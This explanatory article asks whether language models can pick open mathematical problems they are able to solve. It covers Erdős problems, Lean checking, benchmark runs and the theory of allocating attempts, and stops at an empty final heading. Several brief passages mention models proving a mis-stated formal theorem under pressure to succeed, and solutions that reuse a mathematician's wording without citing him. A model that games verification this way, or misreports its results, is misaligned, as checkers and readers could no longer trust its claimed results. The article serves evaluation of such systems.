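# Whether language models can find open problems they are able to solve

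## How does solving a given problem differ from finding one you can solve?

In 2026, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, began to settle mathematical questions that no human had answered. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 guess by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points in the plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, this was the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

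Research involves choosing problems as well as solving them. A mathematician who spends three years on a problem that turns out to be out of reach may be good at solving problems but poor at choosing them. People can choose for a language model, by giving it one problem or a long list, or they can leave the choice to the model. These are different tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether an answer is right.

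### Open problems and what settles them

An open problem is a question with no known published answer, though sometimes the answer is in an old journal and has been overlooked. Mathematicians often state such a question as a conjecture, a statement that someone suspects is true but cannot prove. A proof settles a conjecture by covering every case it applies to. If the conjecture is a general statement, a single counterexample, meaning an object for which the statement fails, is enough to show that it is false.

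*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the conjecture that no three consecutive whole numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors occurs at least twice, as in 8 (2×2×2) or 9 (3×3). A proof must rule out infinitely many trios, whereas a refutation only has to give three consecutive powerful numbers and their factors.

Other counterexamples are much harder to check. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, the extra structure that calculus needs. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one "exotic" sphere is enough to refute the conjecture. However, showing that a given sphere is exotic takes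 a separate proof. More rarely, a statement turns out to be independent, meaning that neither it nor its negation follows from the accepted axioms.

A model's solution is only a candidate until someone confirms it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports dozens of AI-generated proofs on the main website for Erdős's problems. He thinks many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and several of the people who submitted them admit they are not qualified to check it themselves.

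### What Lean checks

Checking proofs by hand is slow. The second round of First Proof, a project that tests models on problems mathematicians have solved but not published, needed a pool of thirty referees for 39 submissions. A computer can check a proof instead if it is written in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already proved in Lean that new proofs can build on.

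The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. It will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, and a model under pressure to succeed may well produce one. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, of the University of Manchester, therefore run every submission through a program called Comparator. It compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, including the definitions the conjecture depends on, rejects any proof that adds extra assumptions, and reruns the whole argument through the kernel. A person still has to confirm that the trusted copy states the conjecture correctly. Software had translated 18 of their 68 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom read each of those translations himself.

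The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows the full procedure. Levent Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities, treats whether the statement is right and whether the proof is valid as separate questions. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several proof checkers then accepted the proof.

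Not every result that comes with Lean code has been through this process. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that in many cases nobody has yet run the necessary tests systematically. A passage from that post, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 theorems out of 290 whose code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The four-sphere papers have a similar gap, because the Lean proof establishes one counterexample while the papers claim infinitely many.

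Testing in Lean can also understate a solver's ability. The model's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model that fails a test in Lean may have found the right idea but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

### The Erdős problems

Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems in papers and letters, and often offered a cash prize for a solution, from $10 into the thousands. Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on erdosproblems.com in 2023. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the site held 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved.

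In the site's FAQ, Bloom says he wants to include all the *interesting* problems, and admits that this is a personal judgement. A prize is enough for a problem to be included. A problem should usually also make sense by itself, which excludes a question like "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma. A few entries are other people's questions that Erdős liked and repeated.

The remaining Erdős problems form a large public pool of short, self-contained questions, mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done comparatively well. The problems have little else in common. Some have shaped whole subfields, and others drew almost no attention until Bloom listed them. "AI solves an Erdős problem" could therefore describe a major result or a few hours' routine work, depending heavily on who chose the problem.

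### Four tasks

When someone assigns a model a problem, they have already judged it worth attempting. Bloom did this for FrontierMath Erdős when he chose 68 conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty, and the contributors to First Proof did it when they took problems from their own research. A success shows that the model can settle the assigned problem at a given cost, but not whether it would have chosen that problem unprompted.

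In a list run, the solver attempts every problem in a large set without choosing among them. Someone still decides what goes on the list, sometimes almost by accident. For example, a Google DeepMind team ran an agent over 353 statements of Erdős problems, which were the ones volunteers had written out in Lean by then. A list run provides a denominator, the number of problems attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Company announcements usually lack one, and Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists providing something like a denominator as one reason for building a fixed set of open problems. The success rate depends on both the solver and the list, so it will not carry over to a harder list.

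A self-chosen target is a problem that the model itself picks from a larger pool before working on it, so the model has to judge which problems it can solve. The choice has to come first, because a model that tries every problem and then writes up whatever worked has done a list run. A success on a self-chosen target reflects both how well the model chooses and how well it solves. Separating the two requires knowing how often the same solver succeeds on random picks from the same pool. The lift is the success rate on the model's own picks divided by the success rate on random picks.

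The model has the most freedom when it poses a new question, because it both chooses the question and judges that it deserves an answer. A correct proof then shows little, since it is easy to invent questions one can already answer. Someone else has to judge whether the question was worth asking, because a proof checker can only verify the answer.

### The same ten problems, four ways

Suppose a solver can settle problems 2, 5 and 9 from a list of ten open problems, with a day of computing each, but cannot solve the other seven. Real solvers are less predictable, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

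| Task | How the problems were chosen | Attempted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned problem | A colleague wants the most famous one, problem 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Assigned problem | A colleague suspects that a known method cracks problem 2 | 1 | 1 |
| List run | No choice | 10 | 3 |
| Self-chosen target | The model picks 2, 4 and 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Self-chosen target | The model picks 1, 7 and 8 | 3 | 0 |
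| New question | The model adds an assumption to problem 7 that makes it easy | 1 | 1 |

The solver is equally good at mathematics in every row, but the success rate ranges from 0% to 100% because the chooser changes. A reader who saw only the second or last row would think the solver was very strong.

A handful of good picks is poor evidence that a model can judge which problems it can solve, even when every proof is certainly correct. The model that picked 2, 4 and 9 succeeded on two thirds of its picks, against three tenths for the whole list, which is a lift of about 2.2. The highest possible lift here is 3.3, for a model that picks only solvable problems. But 22 of the 120 ways to choose three problems out of ten include at least two solvable ones, so a model choosing at random would do this well about 18% of the time.

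### What an assignment gives away

The colleague who handed over problem 2 did part of the work by choosing it. Suppose she cannot solve any of the ten problems herself but can recognise five of the seven that the solver cannot solve. If she picks at random from the other five, the chance that the solver can solve her pick doubles from three in ten to three in five.

First Proof gives the model more information. Its contributors had already solved every problem with short proofs, so a model that knows the rules also knows that a short proof exists, which nobody working on a real open problem knows. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in another of its collections have no solution of the kind the test demands. FrontierMath Erdős reveals less, since the model must prove either the conjecture or its negation without being told which. Bloom was also looking for difficult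 problems, which partly explains why the best of five models settled only two of the 68 in the first controlled run.

The wording of a request may also affect whether a model solves a problem. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began trying batches of Erdős problems on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress if they admitted that the answer was unknown, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. This is the impression of two hobbyists using a model that newer ones have since surpassed, not a controlled comparison. If they were right, a model choosing its own problems, with nobody to make them sound easier, might have passed over ones it could solve.

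### Finding the statement

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark "measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them". They add that in much of research mathematics finding the right question is the harder part, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work it is often much harder to discover what the crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on which a proof rests) should be than to prove them. He describes research as mainly a search for the simplest case that mathematicians do not yet understand, with solving problems secondary.

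Litt wrote the second remark in reply to Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. In a post quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Tsimerman had imagined an oracle that could settle any statement put to it but could not make definitions. He thought its owner would immediately ask it a thousand questions, and that the result would be very different from modern mathematics. Such an oracle would get a perfect score on any assigned problem or list run, but somebody would still have to tell it what to settle.

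Litt is talking about posing questions, the freest of the four tasks. Picking a solvable problem from Bloom's website is more modest, because Erdős has already posed the questions. The line between solving and finding is also not sharp. The conjectures that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved in attempts outside the official benchmark run include the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) on *k* points. The short proof counts the ways to list all the points in order and then mark one that is linked to the first. The key lemma caps that count for any network that lacks some tree on *k* points, which implies that such a network has at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links. The lemma can be proved by ordinary induction once somebody has thought of stating it. Nobody gave the model that statement, so it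 did some finding of Litt's kind, though toward a goal that Erdős and Sós had set.

Litt's account is also one mathematician's description of one kind of mathematics. When mathematicians in a field spend years working out its definitions, they may have no finished question to hand over. Erdős problems are close to the opposite extreme, since Bloom generally admits only questions that make sense by themselves. Much of the evidence about AI and open problems comes from Erdős problems.

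## When does choosing well beat trying everything?

If attempts and checking required no resources, a solver could try every open problem instead of choosing between them. Choice matters when something is scarce, such as computing time or the patience of the experts who check the results. Most of the theory about how to choose is much older than language models.

### Value per dollar

Three numbers describe each problem: *p*, the chance that one attempt settles it; *c*, the resources the attempt uses; and *v*, the value of a solution, in any unit the chooser likes. An attempt is worth *pv* on average. If the chooser has a fixed budget and can try each problem once, and success on one problem doesn't affect the others, the best plan is the set of attempts with the highest total *pv* whose total *c* fits the budget.

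The usual way to choose problems is to rank them by *pv/c*, the expected value per dollar, and fund them in that order until the money runs out. This works because moving a dollar from a problem with a low ratio to an unfunded one with a higher ratio raises the expected total. The rule goes back to George Dantzig's *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (1957).

The argument assumes that money can move one dollar at a time, but nobody can buy a third of an attempt. Take three invented problems and a budget of $1,000:

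| Problem | *p* | *v* | *c* | *pv* | *pv* per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | $400 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 60% | 1 | $300 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 90% | 1 | $600 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The rule selects A and B, worth 1.6, and leaves $300, which is too little for C. But A and C together cost exactly $1,000 and are worth 1.9. According to a standard result in *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite Programming Relaxations for Knapsack* (2010), stopping at the first item that does not fit loses at most the value of the most valuable item, a loss that hardly matters when the budget covers hundreds of attempts.

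If all the problems have the same cost and value, the rule amounts to starting with those the model is most likely to solve. Without a fixed budget, an attempt is worth making whenever *v* exceeds *c/p*, the average cost of a solution across many similar problems. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that a solution on their benchmark costs about $10,000, at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

### A thousand problems

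A hypothetical pool contains 1,000 open problems. The solver can solve 50 of them, each with a 60% chance per attempt, and cannot solve the other 950. Each attempt costs $300. When the solver tries a problem it cannot solve, it produces a convincing but wrong proof 5% of the time. A picker with a lift of three chooses solvable problems 15 times in every 100 picks, compared with 5 in every 100 random picks.

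| Plan | Solvable problems tried | True claims | False claims | Computing cost | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 1,000 | 50 | 30 | about 48 | $300,000 | 39% |
| Try 100 at random | 5 | 3 | about 5 | $30,000 | 39% |
| Try 100 picks, lift of three | 15 | 9 | about 4 | $30,000 | 68% |

The picker cuts the computing cost of a true result from $10,000 to about $3,300. It barely reduces the number of false claims, because 85 of its 100 picks are still hopeless. The share of true claims rises mainly because there are more true ones. A perfect picker would include all 50 solvable problems in its hundred, a lift of ten, and get all 30 results for a tenth of the money.

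But the picker with a lift of three leaves 35 solvable problems untouched. Whether to go on and try the other 900 depends on what it costs to make an attempt and to check a claim. Those 900 attempts would bring 21 more true claims and about 43 false ones, so each further solution would cost:

| | Checking is free | Checking costs $5,000 per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $300 per attempt | $12,900 | $28,200 |
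| $3 per attempt | $130 | $15,400 |

When checking is free and attempts are cheap, there is little reason to choose, because trying every problem on the list finds everything that choosing would have found and more, for a trivial sum. When an expert has to read every claimed solution, making attempts a hundred times cheaper cuts the cost per solution by less than half. More than half of the money was already going to reading claims, about two thirds of which were wrong.

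The number of experts willing to check claims is often the limit, whatever the budget. If they can check only 13, a random 13 from a run on the full list will contain about 5 true claims, while the 13 or so from the picker will contain about 9. Checking in Lean strengthens the case for trying everything, provided that someone has already written the problems correctly in Lean.

These figures depend on how many of the listed problems are solvable. If only 5 of the 1,000 were, trying them all would give 3 true claims and about 50 false ones, so an expert would read roughly 18 proofs for each correct one. The example also assumes that a hopeless problem is equally likely to produce a false claim whoever chose it. This may overstate the benefit of choosing, because a problem that looks solvable may also be one where a flawed proof looks convincing.

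### What a failed attempt reveals

Nobody in this example knows which problems are solvable. For single attempts, this doesn't affect the ranking, because only the average chance of success matters. A random problem has a 5% chance of being solvable, and the solver has a 60% chance of solving it if it is, so *p* is 3%. The uncertainty matters once the solver can try again, because a failed attempt is evidence that the problem isn't solvable.

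After one failure on a random problem, the chance that it is solvable drops from 5% to about 2%, and a second attempt has only a 1.2% chance of success. On the problems the picker chose, first attempts succeed 9% of the time, second attempts 4% and third attempts 1.6%. A first attempt on one of the 900 problems the picker passed over succeeds 2.3% of the time, so the solver should try each pick twice before moving on to the rest of the pool.

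The numbers change if the solver knows the chances but must fix the number of attempts in advance. The tenth attempt on a problem adds a solution only if the first nine fail and it succeeds, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁹. That is 3.9% for a problem with a 10% chance per attempt, but 0.9% if the chance is 1% and only 0.1% if it is 50%, because the first nine attempts will almost certainly have solved such a problem. The solver should therefore give extra attempts to problems of middling difficulty and no attempts to hopeless ones. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, surveyed 221 papers on dividing a language model's computing between tasks and found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest tasks the most attempts. That is nearly optimal when the model can solve most of the tasks. On sets where the model mostly failed, the best such rule achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement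 over an equal split, even when it used the true success rates.

Bae also tested policies with a checker that confirms each success, so that solved problems drop out. With no information to tell the problems apart, no policy did noticeably better than trying them in turn. Using estimates from a related model's past runs on the same problems raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. This improvement almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. At that rate, a problem the solver can't solve has a 56% chance of being marked as solved within 16 attempts, after which the solver stops working on it. Bae mostly replayed stored answers from older, smaller models to problems with known solutions, so the size of these effects may not carry over to open problems. Past runs on the same problems are also harder to use for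 open problems, because nearly all of them will be failures.

Solving one problem can also change the odds of solving others. If a new trick settles one question about graphs, related questions become more likely to be solvable. *Active search* is the statisticians' term for finding as many rare targets as possible when each result changes the odds for the rest. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) tested a method for this in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, using 118,678 known alloys, of which 4% can form a metallic glass. Starting from one known example, the method found about 94 glass-formers with 100 picks, more than 20 times as many as random picks would find. With 900 picks, it found only 89 in the first 100 because it spent some early picks exploring, but it finished with 815, compared with 798 for a method that always picked the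 likeliest candidate.

Alloys with similar ingredients tend to behave alike, so the method can use results from some alloys to predict others. Open problems may not have a similarity measure that works as well. Still, the experiment suggests a drawback to running a whole list at once, since nothing the solver learns from one problem can guide the choice of the next. In ten drug searches with 500 picks each, Jiang and colleagues' method found an average of 295 active compounds when it picked one at a time, and 264 when it picked in batches of 100.

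### When only the best result counts

The *pv/c* rule adds up the value of every success, but sometimes only one success is useful, as when a mathematician has several possible routes to the same theorem, or a company wants one striking result to announce. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) analyses this case as "Pandora's problem". Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each has an opening fee and a prize whose size she does not know, though she knows the odds of each possible size. She can stop at any time, and she keeps only the best prize she has found.

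Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation price*, *z*, which is the prize a searcher would already need to hold to be indifferent about opening the box. Leaving aside delays, *z* is the number at which the expected gain over *z* equals the fee for opening the box. She should open the box with the highest *z* first, and stop once her best prize exceeds the *z* of every closed box. Each *z* depends only on its own box, so she never has to compare all the possible orders.

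In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, otherwise nothing. Ignoring the delays and interest in the original example, alpha alone is worth 62.5 after costs and omega alone is worth 28. Yet the firm should develop omega first, because its reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70. If the firm started with alpha, it would go on to try omega whatever happened, for an expected profit of 75. If it starts with omega, it can skip alpha whenever omega succeeds, which lowers the average cost by 3 and raises the expected profit to 78. Omega still comes first with the delays and interest included, but only by 56.3 to 55.9.

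For a box that contains either a prize *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing, the reservation price is *R* − *c/p*. If the prizes are equal, this means opening the box with the highest *p/c* first, as under the budget rule. When prizes differ, the two rules can disagree. Alpha has the better expected value per dollar, but a long shot with a large prize can end the search early. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". A company that wants one famous theorem may therefore be right to start with problems that would be poor choices for someone trying to solve as many as possible.

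The simple rule fails if Pandora can open only a limited number of boxes. In the example, a firm that could fund only one project should choose alpha. The rule can also fail if the contents of one box give a clue to another's, or if she can stop partway through opening a box. Both conditions occur in research. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways to learn during the search.

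### Deciding what to think about

Deciding whether to abandon a problem halfway belongs to *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two independent proposals from 1968, by Matheson and by I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later treated metareasoning as a sequence of decisions and applied it to the board game Othello. The central quantity in metareasoning is the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in what the agent ends up doing, minus a penalty for the time or energy used. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and stop thinking when none has a positive value (*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, 2024).

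That value is hard to estimate. Hay and colleagues show that a solver tends to stop too early if it continues only when the next step alone seems worth the time. This is because it often takes several steps to change a decision. Proofs are an extreme case, since half a proof may settle nothing. A solver that judged each hour by what it immediately achieved would give up on long arguments.

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, gives the example of a newspaper that has to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing, the best plan divides the time between the first two cities and saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, the best plan spends all six on the third city and saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because work on the third city produces savings only near the end. Conitzer and Sandholm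 prove that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, even when the planner can predict exactly what each hour will achieve, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a task always brings less than the one before, but a proof that yields nothing until the last hour does not fit that pattern.

Language models were poor at choosing which problems to work on in a simple test from Fan, Cheng and colleagues' *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026). Seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, took exams of 5 to 20 competition problems, with one reasoning budget shared across each exam. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions they worked on overlapped with those offering the most points per unit of effort no more than expected by chance, and 32% of their reasoning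 went on questions that the same model had failed even with a large separate budget. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to better questions.

Training can help a model choose which problems to attempt. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to skip problems it was likely to fail. On three-question exams with the hardest questions first and a very tight limit, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. Much of that gain came from more ordinary training, since a version fine-tuned on correct answers, without any predictions of the reasoning needed, reached 0.76. The exam questions had known answers, so these scores don't measure how well models predict their own success on open problems.

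### Solvable but trivial

The picker in the 1,000-problem example looks good because the example treats every solution as equally valuable. Suppose someone adds to the pool 100 routine exercises that have no published answer and that the solver can settle. A picker rewarded only for solvability would choose exactly those 100. The solver would prove all of them, giving the picker a lift of more than seven, but mathematicians would learn almost nothing from the proofs.

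Putting *v* back into the formula fixes this in theory. If an exercise is worth $100 and a real open problem $20,000, an attempt on an exercise has an expected value of $100, while an attempt on one of the original picks, with its 9% chance of success, has an expected value of $1,800. But *p* is easier to train on than *v*, because attempts show whether a problem was solvable, while no proof checker can measure whether it was worth solving. Training or paying a picker by the number of verified solutions in effect gives every problem the same *v*.

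Asking the model to supply *v* may not help much. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate competition problems for interest and difficulty. For the average person, one rating accounted for about 47% of the variation in the other, but for reasoning models the figure was 90% or more. If a model's interest ratings mostly reflect difficulty, its *v* will tend to be high where its *p* is low, favouring hard problems over important ones.

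One precaution is to score the value of problems before counting solutions. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) does this with a rubric that gives AI-proposed conjectures separate scores from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and whether a proof would need new techniques. A conjecture that amounts to "a routine exercise" gets the lowest mark for ambition.

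## How often do models solve open problems that experts picked for them?

Thomas Bloom judged the value of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős before any model tried them. He included a problem only if a human proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He chose 65 of the 652 unsolved problems on his website, and splitting two of them gave 68 conjectures. He and Tom Adamczewski designed the test partly to answer Terence Tao's complaints about the public evidence, which seldom includes failures or costs.

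### One attempt at each conjecture

In Adamczewski and Bloom's official run, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. The models had Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no hints or internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 settled none.

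One of the two, problem 74, is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points never share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if deleting a few links from any finite part of it left that part needing only two. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the number of deletions allowed grows slowly enough with the size of the part. The other, problem 126, is about how many different primes must divide the sums when *n* different whole numbers are added in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved a minimum that grows like log *n*, and Erdős wanted a better one. The model's best proof gives a minimum that grows like √*n*.

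These solutions cost $218 and $247. The 66 other attempts used up their budgets, and most of them actually spent nearly twice the limit. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the meter used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded one success, a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405. Nearly doubling the budget had thus raised the score only from two to three.

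### Trying again

Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and changes to the agent's setup. The total rose to five conjectures, at a cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Settled in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes dividing sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
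| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks (the Erdős–Sós conjecture) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Various | Open | 0 of 172 | |

All of these conjectures met Bloom's standard, but the model settled two of them on every attempt and never settled most of the others. It succeeded in 14 of the table's 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every conjecture had offered that same chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts on a particular one would be about one in seven million, so luck cannot explain the difference.

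No one could have predicted from a problem's history which group it belonged to. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. The proof of problem 548 is short and elementary, but the model found it in only one of three attempts. It also settled problem 571 in one of three, although Bloom considers that proof the hardest of the five.

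The number of ways to solve a problem may be a better clue to how reliably a model will solve it. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. The model may have been reliable on 74 and 126 because it could miss one argument and still find another. But nobody can count the ways to solve a problem before finding some of them.

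The repeated attempts also help compare the models. A score of two to zero from one attempt each could easily be chance. But GPT-6 Astra settled problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both, which looks like a real difference in ability.

The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Nearly all the money went to failed attempts, which a good judge of tractability could avoid.

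The 172 failures are weaker evidence about any single conjecture. If the model can settle a problem one time in three, it will still fail three times in a row 30% of the time, so a few of the 56 might be like problem 571. There can't have been many, because if ten had been that tractable, the model would have settled about seven.

Whether a problem is tractable depends on the solver and its budget. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark on 1 September 2026, it described breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, the page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month had settled many of them. At least five of the 17 must be conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed on at least twice. The 17 solutions come from many solvers with different and mostly undisclosed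 budgets, so they do not amount to a success rate of 25%.

### Problems with a checkable answer

Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses purpose-built programs called verifiers, rather than Lean, to test solutions. Each solution is an object or an algorithm. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a computer can check one almost instantly.

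Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. The board sorts them into four tiers, based more on the importance of a solution than on its difficulty. To qualify for the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A strong researcher would be pleased with a "Solid Result" as a typical piece of work. A "Major Advance" would get the attention of a whole area such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians and might rank among the year's best results. Epoch AI says the board chose the lower tier when in doubt.

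Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem but does not publish percentage scores. It retires a problem once an AI has solved it, and removes it if a human solves it first. It has also removed problems for other reasons. According to its changelog (Epoch AI, 2026), the list contained 50 problems on 31 July 2026, after Epoch AI removed two whose verifiers might have missed correct solutions. In March it removed another problem, which an AI had solved, because no solution would have been publishable in its own right. This kept the standard consistent but also removed an AI success from the record. Since June, the website has not shown failed AI attempts. The collection is therefore a good record of which notable problems have been solved, but a poor source of success rates.

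Deciding who solved a problem has been difficult too. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. The same week, it credited humans with a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, a finite group of symmetries, because one of the solvers thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI then counted a solution as AI's only if the AI had worked completely autonomously. On 16 September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people solved by directing an AI and would probably not have solved without it. Epoch AI suggests that anyone who needs a yes-or-no count treat these as AI solutions. That makes sense for tracking what AI contributes to mathematics, but less sense for judging how well a model can solve an assigned problem without help.

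### Problems the contributors had already solved

First Proof began informally in February 2026, when companies and the public had a week to try ten problems. For some problems in OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people chose the best of a few attempts. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the organisers could not always tell how much of the work a model had done alone.

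Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran every test themselves for the second batch (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The contributors supplied problems from their own research, with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a time limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the final ten problems. The organisers dropped one candidate at this stage because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper that led quickly to the answer.

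Four systems then had 24 hours to work on the ten problems. At least two specialists read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning a referee would trust an expert in the field to fix any error without checking the correction.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. The best single system, ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), passed six. In ProofCouncil, one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it, for as many rounds as necessary. Every few rounds, a new critic that has not seen the earlier discussion takes over. This helped on one problem, where the experienced critic accepted seven incomplete drafts and the new critics rejected them all. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro by itself, with one query per problem,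 cost about $12 and passed four of the nine problems that ProofCouncil had answered.

How long a problem had taken people was a poor predictor of whether a model would solve it. Larry Guth estimated that he had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation took its contributors four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Richard Schwartz thought his problem, a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, might take years for someone who didn't know his published proof of the original conjecture. Three systems solved it, all by adapting that proof, and several of the solutions borrowed his wording without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that the systems did best when a problem resembled something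 already in the literature.

The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to twelve pages and gave negative marks for wrong answers, so a system was better off submitting nothing than guessing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts a problem as passed if the referees' average score for correctness was at least 0.5. By that measure, ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, a system called MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that by then both ProofCouncil and MerLean used GPT-6 Astra alongside other models. The software built around a model can apparently lower its score as well as raise it.

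The rise from six passes to nine doesn't cleanly measure progress, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Testing later systems on the old problems doesn't give a clean measure either. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch, but an AI judged the proofs, one answer was only partial, and the human solutions had been public since June.

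### Problems from current research

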